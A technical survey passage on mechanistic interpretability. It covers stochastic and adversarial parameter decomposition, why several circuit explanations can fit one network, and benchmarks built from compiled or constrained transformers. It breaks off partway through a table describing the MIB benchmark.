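Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed a related method in 2025, local loss landscape decomposition. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025), it looks for directions in weight space that can rebuild each example's gradient, using only a few per example. Combining several directions suits predictions that take several steps, whereas Michaud and colleagues put each prediction in a single group. But local loss landscape decomposition still relies on gradients.

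### Masks between g and 1

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the June 2025 replacement, splits each weight matrix $W^l$ into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^{\top}$$

$V_c^l$ is the direction a subcomponent reads, and $U_c^l$ is the direction it writes. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so SPD can also separate mechanisms in superposition.

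Each subcomponent has a **causal importance** $g$ between 0 and 1, which changes from input to input and indicates how much of the subcomponent the network needs. A small helper network predicts it from how strongly the current activations match the direction that the subcomponent reads. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,\qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

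so the mask falls anywhere between $g$ and 1. If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g$ is 0, it can be fully on, absent or anything in between. An importance of 0.95 means that SPD can weaken it by up to 5%.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the helper networks together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l|^p$$

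The first term is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The second measures how far the randomly masked network's output is from the original's, and the third does the same with masks in only one layer at a time. The last term penalises high importances. With every $g$ at 1, the output would match the original but the penalty would be highest, while lowering every $g$ to 0 would remove the penalty but let the random masks disrupt the output. Training therefore gives a high importance only to subcomponents that are needed to reproduce the output.

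This is a better test than a gradient score because it can detect a subcomponent that matters even when its gradient is zero. Suppose a later part of the network outputs its input, capped at 1, and one subcomponent supplies an input of 3. The gradient is zero at 3, so a gradient score would miss the subcomponent, as can happen with EAP. Multiplying the input by a random mask between 0 and 1 lowers the output below 1 whenever the mask is below 1/3, which happens in a third of draws. Training can prevent this drop by raising the subcomponent's importance to 1/3.

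Now suppose two subcomponents each supply 3. Removing either one alone changes nothing, as with backup heads. Random masks weaken both at once, and in 1 of 18 draws the total falls below 1. Training then has to give at least one of them some importance, though the choice may be arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a subcomponent can therefore be causally important even if removing it alone would not change the output.

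### Toy models with known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. Some compress many input features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, so each column of the compressing matrix should be a separate mechanism. Others compute x + ReLU(x) for each of about 100 inputs, using half as many neurons as inputs.

| Network | Expected mechanisms | Result |
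|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 columns | Cosine 1.000, length 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 columns | Cosine 1.000, length 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra layer that changes nothing | 5 columns and one rank-2 layer | Cosine 1.000, length 0.992; extra layer in 2 pieces |
| 40 in 10, with the same kind of layer | 40 columns and one rank-10 layer | Cosine 1.000, length 1.031; extra layer in 10 pieces |
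| 100 functions, one MLP | 100 in the input weights | 100 found |
| 100 functions, two MLPs | 100, each spread over both MLPs | 100 found, with slightly exaggerated neuron contributions |
| 102 functions, three MLPs | 102, each spread over all three | 102 found |

The cosine compares the direction of each recovered column with the true one, and the length is relative to the true length. APD recovered columns that were about 10% too short in the first two networks and failed on the networks with the extra layer.

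These are very good results, but the output weights of the function networks are a less convincing case. SPD split them into 50 or 51 pieces that are nearly always active together, which the researchers count as a single mechanism. APD had found about 100 separate mechanisms. Before running SPD, the researchers weren't sure which answer was right. They now believe APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k. That may be true, but they used SPD to decide what the mechanism was, so the result can't also count as a successful recovery.

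The tests are also easier than finding intermediate steps. Each input feature was active on only 5% or 1% of inputs, so SPD had many examples where one mechanism was active without the others. The mechanisms also run in parallel, and none of them computes a result like a + b for another to use.

### Two steps in a small transformer

Christensen and Smith applied SPD to a network that does have an intermediate step. It has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. A special token appears at a random place in each sequence and again at the end, and the network has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. The first layer marks the token that comes after the special one, and the second layer attends to the marked token and copies it. SPD was run without labels for this mark, which is the intermediate variable.

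The researchers changed the helper networks so that a subcomponent's importance at one token could depend on other tokens. SPD then needed just one subcomponent each for the first layer's queries, keys and values and the second layer's queries and keys. The second layer's values had 11, with about five active at a time. They think this is because the head has to copy any of 128 possible tokens, which takes more than one direction.

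They also found that, in the first step, the first layer's key subcomponent gives each token a key that matches the position after it. When they removed the position information from the marked token's query, its attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

The researchers knew what circuit to expect, which made it much easier to recognise. But SPD recovered both steps from the final answer alone. The network it produced matched the original more closely at the output than inside. Their outputs differed by a KL divergence of about 0.0001, while their attention patterns differed by 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. The loss covered only the last token's prediction, so some of the first-layer attention may have changed because it doesn't affect the answer.

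Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so few examples, SPD can build a new mechanism out of weights that those sentences don't use, instead of finding the model's existing one. For instance, it could write "golf" directly in the last layer. To make this harder, they masked a random subset of layers at each training step and left the others as they were.

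The result had 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely, with little effect on other facts. After the edit, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods".

Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stores the fact that Woods plays golf. However, Woods always appears with golf in the decomposition data, so SPD could not separate recognising his name from recalling his sport. Asking the edited model for his nationality would be a useful test. If it could no longer answer, the subcomponent would be more likely to represent Woods himself.

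### Worst-case masks and a whole language model

Random masks can miss a bad combination. In the earlier example, if five subcomponents each supplied 3, the total would fall below 1 in only 1 of 29,160 random draws, so the problem would hardly ever come up in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that when decompositions were trained with random masks alone, some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts made the output worse than random.

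Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps the random masks and adds a second set, which an optimiser chooses to make the masked network's output differ as much as possible from the original network's. The optimiser takes three gradient steps on each batch of text to increase this difference. Training then changes the subcomponents and importances to reduce it.

Complete robustness to masking would be too strict a requirement. Suppose 500 inactive subcomponents each add 0.01 to some value and another 500 each add −0.01. Their total is zero, but an optimiser that removed only the negative ones would raise it to 5. The researchers don't want this to make all 1,000 count as important, so they carry the harmful masks over from one batch to the next. This favours faults that affect many inputs over noise on a single input.

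VPD also penalises subcomponents that are active too often. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on n tokens and 0 elsewhere, this penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. For one subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs on four tokens each, this expression equals 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. For two subcomponents with one job each, the total is about 18.6, so the penalty favours separating the jobs. Another term keeps the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents small, and training treats that difference as always removable.

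Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 weight matrices, excluding the embeddings, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these were used, with an average of 205 needed per token.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks. The last column gives the share of the original training that the model needed to predict text equally well.

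| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the supposedly necessary parts therefore loses a lot of what the model learned late in training. Still, the result compares well with the figure of about 10% for the sparse autoencoder in GPT-4, which replaced only one layer. The researchers caution that this comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently.

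The worst-case results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. The importances are fairly reliable for typical combinations of removed parts, but removing some combinations of parts that VPD marks as unneeded still drastically changes the output.

VPD has a clearer advantage in how finely it divides the model. For a transcoder, this depends partly on the transcoder's size, but VPD kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, by this test's count, when the number available ranged from half to four times the original. A narrow subcomponent that helps on only a few inputs tends to disrupt the output when a mask switches it on for other inputs. VPD also predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when all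 the methods had the same training objective.

The decomposition also revealed steps inside the attention layers that don't correspond to single heads. One query subcomponent in the second layer responds to most forms of "to be", but it is usually causally important only after words such as "it" or "there". The researchers traced this to two key subcomponents that respond to those words. Together, these subcomponents detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", mostly in one head and less in another. Nobody had proposed this variable beforehand. The detector isn't very precise and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

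### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new importances for this prompt, aiming to preserve only the probability of "her". With adversarial masks, 150 subcomponents remained.

They then computed how much each subcomponent contributes to the others. If $a_{c'}$ and $a_c$ are the activations of a source and a target subcomponent, the attribution is

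$$\operatorname{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

The asterisk means the gradient can't pass through any other subcomponent, which leaves only the direct effect. Suppose the source affects the target directly with a slope of 1, and through a third subcomponent with slopes of 3 and 0.5. The ordinary gradient is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, but with the other path blocked it is 1. If the source has an activation of 2 and an importance of 1, its attribution is 2 rather than 5. The indirect effect appears in the graph as two separate steps.

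The strongest contributions to the prediction "her" came along two paths. In the first, subcomponents in the first MLP respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries gender information to the token "lost". These attention subcomponents are active on nearly every token, so this step seems to be part of a general mechanism for copying from the previous token. Removing the subcomponent that writes the gender information changed the model's top prediction to "his". The second path detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

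Pruning without random or adversarial masks left only six subcomponents, which closely match these two paths. The probability of "her" depends strongly on the masks for everything else:

| Graph | Lowest masks allowed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they don't suppress other parts of the model that favour different words. The researchers suspect that many published circuits are incomplete in the same way, because they were tested by ablating everything else at once. However, the adversarial masks create networks that would almost never arise otherwise, and even the larger graph loses some accuracy under them. The number of subcomponents we count as part of the prediction therefore depends on how much robustness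 we require. Nobody has worked out what most of the 150 do.

The same analysis on "The prince lost" gave 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150. The path from "lost" was the same, but the path for gender was different. The subcomponents on the gender path respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with the six main subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default, and that the intermediate variable is closer to "the person is female" than to a neutral record of gender.

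A second case separates two steps more clearly. After "< u , v", the model predicted ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention outputs from the third layer at the last token reduced this to 0.02 and raised the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model could apparently still detect that a bracket was open, but could no longer identify which kind.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete them with "o". The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method using 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They admit that they chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed to be devoted to it.

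### The supervision that remains

VPD compares the masked model's next-token probabilities with the original model's at every position in the text. It doesn't need the correct next tokens or labels for any sub-task. It also doesn't need counterfactual pairs or replacement activations, because it removes part of the weights by setting it to zero.

The method must still preserve the network's final output, and this determines which steps it can find. If the network computes something that never affects its predictions on the training text, the importance of the parts involved should fall to zero. Steps that only affect the prediction of a later token still count, because the method compares outputs across the whole text. But to study one prediction, as with "her", researchers have to choose an output token, and the pruning then removes whatever doesn't help predict it.

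No part of the loss compares intermediate activations with those of the original network, which is how the first-layer attention in Christensen and Smith's experiment could change. People or language models still have to decide what each subcomponent does. Some of the automatic descriptions missed obvious patterns, such as that some subcomponents are mainly active near the start of a text.

### Parts that always work together

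In the two-neuron network, an input with c = 0 favoured the split into a + b and c. If neither c nor a + b is ever zero in the training data, each split needs both of its parts on every input, so counting active parts gives no reason to prefer the split that reveals the sum. The 50 pieces of the output weights in the function networks had the same problem. They add up to the right matrix, but their individual directions are arbitrary because they are always active together.

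Steps in different layers are easier to separate, because each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix. Separating them becomes harder again when researchers group subcomponents into larger parameter components. VPD's method groups subcomponents that are important on the same tokens, so it could merge two steps that always occur together, like the clustering of predictions in the previous section. It could also split a single mechanism across several groups, because it doesn't account for links between tokens. In the small transformer, for example, the query and key subcomponents of one attention step are active at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analysis, because individual subcomponents were usually interpretable without them.

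### Settings, cost and the nonlinear steps

SPD no longer requires k, but its results still depend on its settings. In the network with 100 functions, too weak a penalty on importances made several subcomponents respond to the same input. Too strong a penalty split the output weights into about 100 pieces, close to the answer the researchers had rejected in APD. The results for the two- and three-MLP networks also varied with the random starting point. Christensen and Smith set the coefficient on the term for matching the original weights to 1,000 for their small transformer and 1,000,000 for GPT-2, compared with 1 in the simplest toy models. Without known mechanisms to compare against, it is hard to tell which settings are right.

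VPD also requires a lot of computing power. It predicts importances with an eight-layer transformer that reads the activations going into all 24 matrices. Based on its published dimensions, this transformer has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Llama-3.1-8B, which several of the earlier studies used, is about 120 times as large as the decomposed model. The researchers suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts to save computing power, but Christensen and Smith found that using too few examples makes the method more likely to produce mechanisms that the model doesn't have.

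Even a perfect decomposition of the weights would leave part of the computation unexplained. The two-neuron network multiplies a + b by c when it squares u and v. Squaring is a fixed nonlinear function, not a weight, so neither part of the decomposition does the multiplication. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about their language model. Their attributions show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given prompt, but not how the nonlinear functions between them turn one value into the next.

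## Why several accounts of the intermediate steps can fit one network

The two-neuron network multiplies a + b by c by squaring its neurons and subtracting. Both descriptions of its steps, as a multiplication and as squaring and subtracting, are correct, but a third description that predicts every output equally well is false. Researchers need to tell correct descriptions from false ones in networks they don't already understand, and the usual tests often can't.

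### Three accounts of (a + b) × c

| Account | Predicts every output | Consistent with u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Add a and b, then multiply by c | yes | yes |
| Form ac and bc, then add them | yes | no |
| Square u and v, subtract, then divide by 4 | yes | yes |

The outputs can't distinguish between these accounts, because the three formulas are equal for every a, b and c. The activations rule out the second one. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, the neurons are u = 5 and v = 1. Exchanging a and b leaves both neurons unchanged, but ac rises from 2 to 4. The later parts of the network receive only u and v, and nothing computed from those alone can equal 2 in one case and 4 in the other, so the network never forms ac. This argument needs inputs in which a and b vary separately. If b were always 1, u and v would determine a, and the later parts could compute ac.

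Patching doesn't help us choose between the other two accounts. Suppose we raise u from 5 to 7 and leave v at 1. According to the third account, the output should be (49 − 1)/4 = 12. According to the first, a + b is now (7 + 1)/2 = 4 and c is (7 − 1)/2 = 3, so the output should also be 12. The two accounts agree for any values of u and v.

The first and third accounts don't conflict, since the third explains how the network carries out the multiplication in the first. But they lead us to expect different intermediate values. After the squaring, the network holds 25 and 1, which it would also hold if a + b were 2 and c were 3. So the sum is available before the squaring but not afterward, and no single component multiplies it by c.

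### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first started from the network, running every possible circuit with the rest deleted and keeping those that still computed XOR. For each neuron in these circuits, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched its activations. They found 85 circuits with 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

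They also started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent each formula's intermediate variables. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

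These totals overstate the disagreement, because many of the explanations hardly differ. For a second XOR network, the paper lists the four formulas, out of 56, that passed. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same formula with some values negated. The other two also differ only by negation. They compute XOR and then check that at least one input is 1, which is always true when XOR is true. The four formulas have twelve mappings in total, and all twelve use the same first-layer neuron to represent whether both inputs are 1. Some real ambiguity remains, because either of two other neurons can represent whether at least one input is 1.

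Other differences arise because the search allowed only true-or-false variables. One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations. In half of them, a first-layer neuron represents "not both inputs are 1", with the cutoff at an activation of −0.003. In the other half, the same neuron represents "neither input is 1", with the cutoff at 0.321. The neuron must therefore have separate activation ranges for zero, one and two inputs equal to 1, so it carries something like the sum of the inputs. Each interpretation had to split this sum in one of two places.

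XOR is also an easy test, with only four inputs apart from added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the tasks grew to four gates. Harder tasks may therefore allow fewer explanations, but not necessarily just one. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the whole network when combined with the complete first half, so the whole network has at least as many.

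### A map that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates the activations before patching them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible function φ can replace the rotation. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations on two inputs, the patched activations become

$$\phi^{-1}\big(P\,\phi(h') + (I-P)\,\phi(h)\big)$$

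where $P$ again selects the coordinates assigned to the variable.

They proved that if φ is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task passes this test on any network that meets five conditions. There is always some φ that makes every patch produce the output the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm gets a perfect score whether or not the network uses it.

| Condition | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
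| The possible inputs are countable (we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) | True of text and digital images |
| Different inputs never have identical activations at any layer | Proven for transformers with random starting weights and exact arithmetic, except in cases with probability zero |
| At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for most tokens in language models |
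| The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with one neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks and simple algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Researchers rarely explain a behaviour the network doesn't have |

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. Because different inputs have different activations, the activations identify the input and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. φ can store all this information in each coordinate. Replacing one coordinate with its value from another input creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, and φ⁻¹ has to turn this combination back into activations. Nothing restricts which activations it returns, so we can choose ones that make the rest of the network give the predicted answer, and φ in effect contains a lookup table of the algorithm's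 answers. There are always enough suitable activations because they are uncountable, while the combinations are countable.

The false account of the arithmetic network can pass with a much simpler φ. The theorem doesn't apply to the original network, because exchanging a and b leaves its activations unchanged. But suppose we add a third neuron, w, that copies a and has no effect on the output. The three neurons now determine a, b and c, so we can define φ as

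$$\phi(u,v,w) = (ac,\; bc,\; c)$$

which is invertible as long as c isn't zero. For a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, the coordinates are (2, 4, 2). Now replace the first with its value for a = 3, b = 1 and c = 5, which is 15. Converting (15, 4, 2) back gives a = 7.5, b = 2 and c = 2, so u = 11.5 and v = 7.5, and the network outputs 19. That is 15 + 4, as the account "form ac and bc, then add them" predicts.

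The same thing happens for any pair of inputs where c isn't zero, so the false account scores 100%. But the network never computes ac; the multiplication happens in φ and the matching division in φ⁻¹. No rotation of the three neurons could pass this test, because rotations only scale and add activations and can't multiply one activation by another.

### Alignments with untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained invertible neural networks to act as φ and tested them on new inputs.

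They first returned to the task from Geiger and colleagues' DAS study, in which a network compares four objects in two pairs. When they used rotations, the scores for the two equality variables fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stops using them. But the scores were close to perfect in every layer when they used nonlinear maps. The most complex maps also scored above 80% on networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

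One algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and works out the rest in a single step, scored only around 50% with every type of map. When the researchers trained φ on only 1,000 examples, this algorithm scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it didn't exceed 55% even on the training data. In practice, then, a nonlinear map of limited size can't fit every algorithm.

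For the indirect-object task, the proposed variable was whether the names appear in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. The researchers tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on all four with random starting weights, before any training. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it requires a network that solves the task. Rotations came close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy over the course of training.

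The test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The map still scored perfectly on the trained model, where a rotation also scored fairly well. In their discussion, the researchers write more generally that the map failed to generalise, but their detailed results show this only for the untrained model.

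Another of their experiments closely resembles the choice between (a + b)c and ac + bc. The task is to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is logically the same as "B and (A or C)". A, B and C each state whether two objects are equal. The researchers trained one network to store the intermediate values of the first formula in its second layer, and another to store those of the second. They then tested both formulas on both networks:

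| Formula the network learned to use | Formula tested | Score with a rotation | Score with a nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | the same | perfect | close to perfect |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | about 75% | close to perfect |
| B and (A or C) | the same | perfect | perfect |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | about 65% | perfect |

Searches using rotations found the right formula both times, while searches using nonlinear maps couldn't distinguish between the formulas. This is good evidence for restricting the map, although the networks were easy cases for rotations. Training had put each intermediate value in its own set of neurons, so even a search without rotation found the right formula. A network that stored the values nonlinearly might give a different result.

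### Searching for the best circuit

The XOR network has 18 connections, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subsets, and a computer can try them all. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so the number of subsets has 9,781 digits, and no computer could try them all. A cleverer method might not need to, but Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham that found such searches computationally intractable.

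Results of this kind usually concern the worst case. They show that no method can answer a question quickly for every possible network, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A typical proof constructs a network that encodes a hard logic puzzle, so that a quick way to find the right circuit would also solve the puzzle quickly. Networks trained on text may look nothing like the constructed one, so these results don't imply that a particular trained network is hard to analyse. Similarly, programs that check computer chip designs routinely solve large logic problems, even though the general problem is intractable in the same sense.

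We shouldn't expect a fast search to come with a guarantee for all networks. Suppose two components each supply enough of a signal that the network needs only one of them. ACDC, the search that deletes edges one by one, removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The order of testing therefore determines the circuit, and the result doesn't show that the other component would also have worked.

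More computing power would solve this problem but not the ambiguity in the XOR network, where an exhaustive search is already easy and returns 85 circuits.

### Circuits as estimates from a sample

Researchers also choose which inputs to use, and a different selection can produce a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes circuit discovery as an estimation problem. Each component $e$ has some true importance over all the relevant inputs, and researchers estimate it by combining scores from a sample. The circuit is then

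$$C = \mathcal{A}\big(\{\hat S(e)\},\,\Lambda\big)$$

where $\hat S(e)$ is the estimated importance, $\mathcal{A}$ is the procedure that selects components, and $\Lambda$ stands for its settings, such as the threshold for keeping a component. The circuit therefore depends on the sample, the procedure and the settings as well as on the network. According to the paper, researchers seldom report how uncertain or stable their circuits are.

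In the two-neuron network, whether a neuron is included in the circuit can depend on which counterfactual pairs are sampled. Neuron v had an attribution score of −1 when a changed and +0.5 when c changed. Suppose a third of all counterfactual pairs change a in that way and two thirds change c in that way. A researcher draws ten pairs at random, averages the scores, and keeps v if the average is above 0.15 or below −0.15. If one pair changes a and nine change c, the average is 0.35 and the researcher keeps v, but if three change a and seven change c, the average is 0.05 and the researcher drops it. Over many repetitions, v would be in the circuit about 51% of the time. Neuron u would always be in the circuit, because its scores of 5 and 2.5 always average above 0.15.

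A larger sample would reduce the random variation in the result but wouldn't make it more accurate, because the search averages signed scores. The true average for v is exactly zero, so with enough pairs the search would nearly always leave v out, even though the network can't compute the product without it. Averaging the absolute values of the scores would give 0.67 and keep v.

Circuits also varied in real models when Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their searches on one copying task. Repeating a search on new samples would at least show which components appear every time.

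### Ways to narrow the choice

Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions deals with the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified. It excludes maps such as the one that multiplies a by c. They recommend this restriction when there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. A linear search could miss variables that are stored nonlinearly, as sequences are in some recurrent networks they mention. Rotations may also have learned part of the task themselves, because they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. The restriction does little to narrow down the explanations of the XOR networks, because those explanations already used simple mappings to individual neurons or groups of neurons.

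Preferring the shortest description helps most with unnecessary steps, such as checking that at least one input is 1 after computing XOR. But we need to count the map's length as well as the algorithm's. Otherwise we'd choose "add a and b, then multiply by c" for every network that computes this function, including one that forms ac and bc. Research on probes has produced ways to measure this trade-off between complexity and accuracy, though Sutter and colleagues say it never settled how to choose. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, since rejecting a completely different explanation for having one more node seems arbitrary. In their experiments, simplicity couldn't single out one explanation.

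One suggested response to the large number of valid circuits is a stricter test. An explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, and researchers should show why they can leave out the components they exclude. The random and adversarial masks used in parameter decomposition come closer to meeting this test than deleting everything outside a circuit at once.

Testing on new inputs can catch a map that has memorised its training data, but only if the inputs are new enough. For example, the map that failed on new names passed when only the sentences were new. Even then, it can't catch every false account. The map from u, v and w to ac, bc and c works for all inputs where c isn't zero, so more inputs of that kind wouldn't rule it out. We'd still need to restrict the map or take its length into account.

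Finally, we can accept several descriptions and use whichever suits our purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that refer to different quantities but make the same predictions. They also note that defenders of DAS answered one criticism partly by arguing that its explanations are useful for predicting and controlling a network, even if they misdescribe the network's mechanism.

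This is a sensible way to treat the two correct accounts of the arithmetic network. Someone who wants to know how the output responds to a and b can use the sum, while someone who wants to edit the weights of u needs to know about the squares. It doesn't justify using the account with ac and bc to find the components responsible for each step. That account predicts the outputs correctly, but the network has no component that computes ac.

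## Tests on networks whose intermediate steps are known

The arithmetic network with neurons u and v is simple enough that we can reject a false account of its steps by hand. Nobody can do this for a language model. To test a method, researchers can instead build a network whose steps they know in advance and check whether the method finds them. They can set the weights directly from a program, or train the network so that chosen components follow a program.

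### Networks compiled from programs

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns human-readable programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. One RASP program, xproportion, outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a x x", it outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The program first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks so far. Researchers know the correct value of this intermediate variable, the mark, on every input because the program defines it, and they know which component computes it because the compiler assigns it to one.

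In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, tested a search method on xproportion and on a program that reverses a list. Their method, Edge Pruning, gives each edge from a component $j$ to a later component $i$ an adjustable number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. The input to component $i$ becomes

$$\sum_j \big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big)$$

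where $y_j$ is the normal output of component $j$ and $\tilde y_j$ is its replacement. Training removes as many edges as possible while keeping the final output close to the full network's. With zeros as replacements, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC had already done so in 2023, so these two networks can no longer show which of the two methods is better.

ACDC had done poorly on the same networks when the replacement activations came from other inputs. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) attributed this to the answer key. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit as the edges that the network needs when everything else is set to zero. Suppose one component outputs 4 on every input and a later component divides by it. Replacing the 4 with zero breaks the network, but replacing it with the component's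 output on another input changes nothing, because that output is also 4. The component therefore belongs to the circuit under the first kind of ablation but not the second, so even a compiled network has no single correct circuit until someone specifies the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues made a new key using activations from other inputs, and changed two other algorithms to remove edges instead of nodes. All three algorithms then recovered the key perfectly.

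### Networks trained to follow a program

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and none of its features are in superposition. A search method tuned on compiled networks might not work on ordinary ones, so they trained 86 transformers to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 follow circuits from Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

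They started from an existing method called interchange intervention training, in which researchers assign each variable of a program to a component of the network. During training, researchers run the program and the network on one input, but set a variable and its component to the values they take on a second input. They then penalise any difference between the program's output and the network's.

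The weakness of this method is that it never tests the components that have no assigned variable. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and we assign the result to the first of three nodes. Training could produce nodes that hold 3x + 2, x and −x, which the network adds up. With x = 1, the output is 5. If we replace the first node's value with its value for x = 4, the output is 14, which matches the program's output for x = 4. But if we replace only the second node's value in the same way, the output is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although this node shouldn't affect the output.

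Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output caused by patching an unassigned component. They trained each of their 16 main models until it passed every test of both kinds on held-out inputs.

To check whether these networks are realistic, they also trained ordinary transformers on some of the same tasks. They ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and compared how accuracy changed. In all 11 cases they sampled, the ordinary transformer's results correlated more closely with the constrained network's results than with the compiled network's. This is decent evidence that ACDC behaves similarly on constrained networks and ordinary transformers, but it doesn't show that the ordinary transformers follow the program.

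On the 16 main models, ACDC did better than a method that learns a mask over nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG was highly competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

These scores measure whether a method finds the components of the whole circuit, not whether it can tell which component holds which intermediate variable. The networks could also be used to test the latter, since their training fixes which component holds each variable. Gupta and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders should recover the values of the circuit's nodes, but they left this comparison out. Each of their networks does only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition.

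### Benchmarking searches for components

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies standard tests mostly to ordinary language models. Its first track tests methods for finding the components that matter to the final answer, and its second tests methods for finding a named variable in the activations.

| Task | Example | Variable in the second track |
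|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "…John gave an apple to" → "Mary" | Position and identity of the repeated name |
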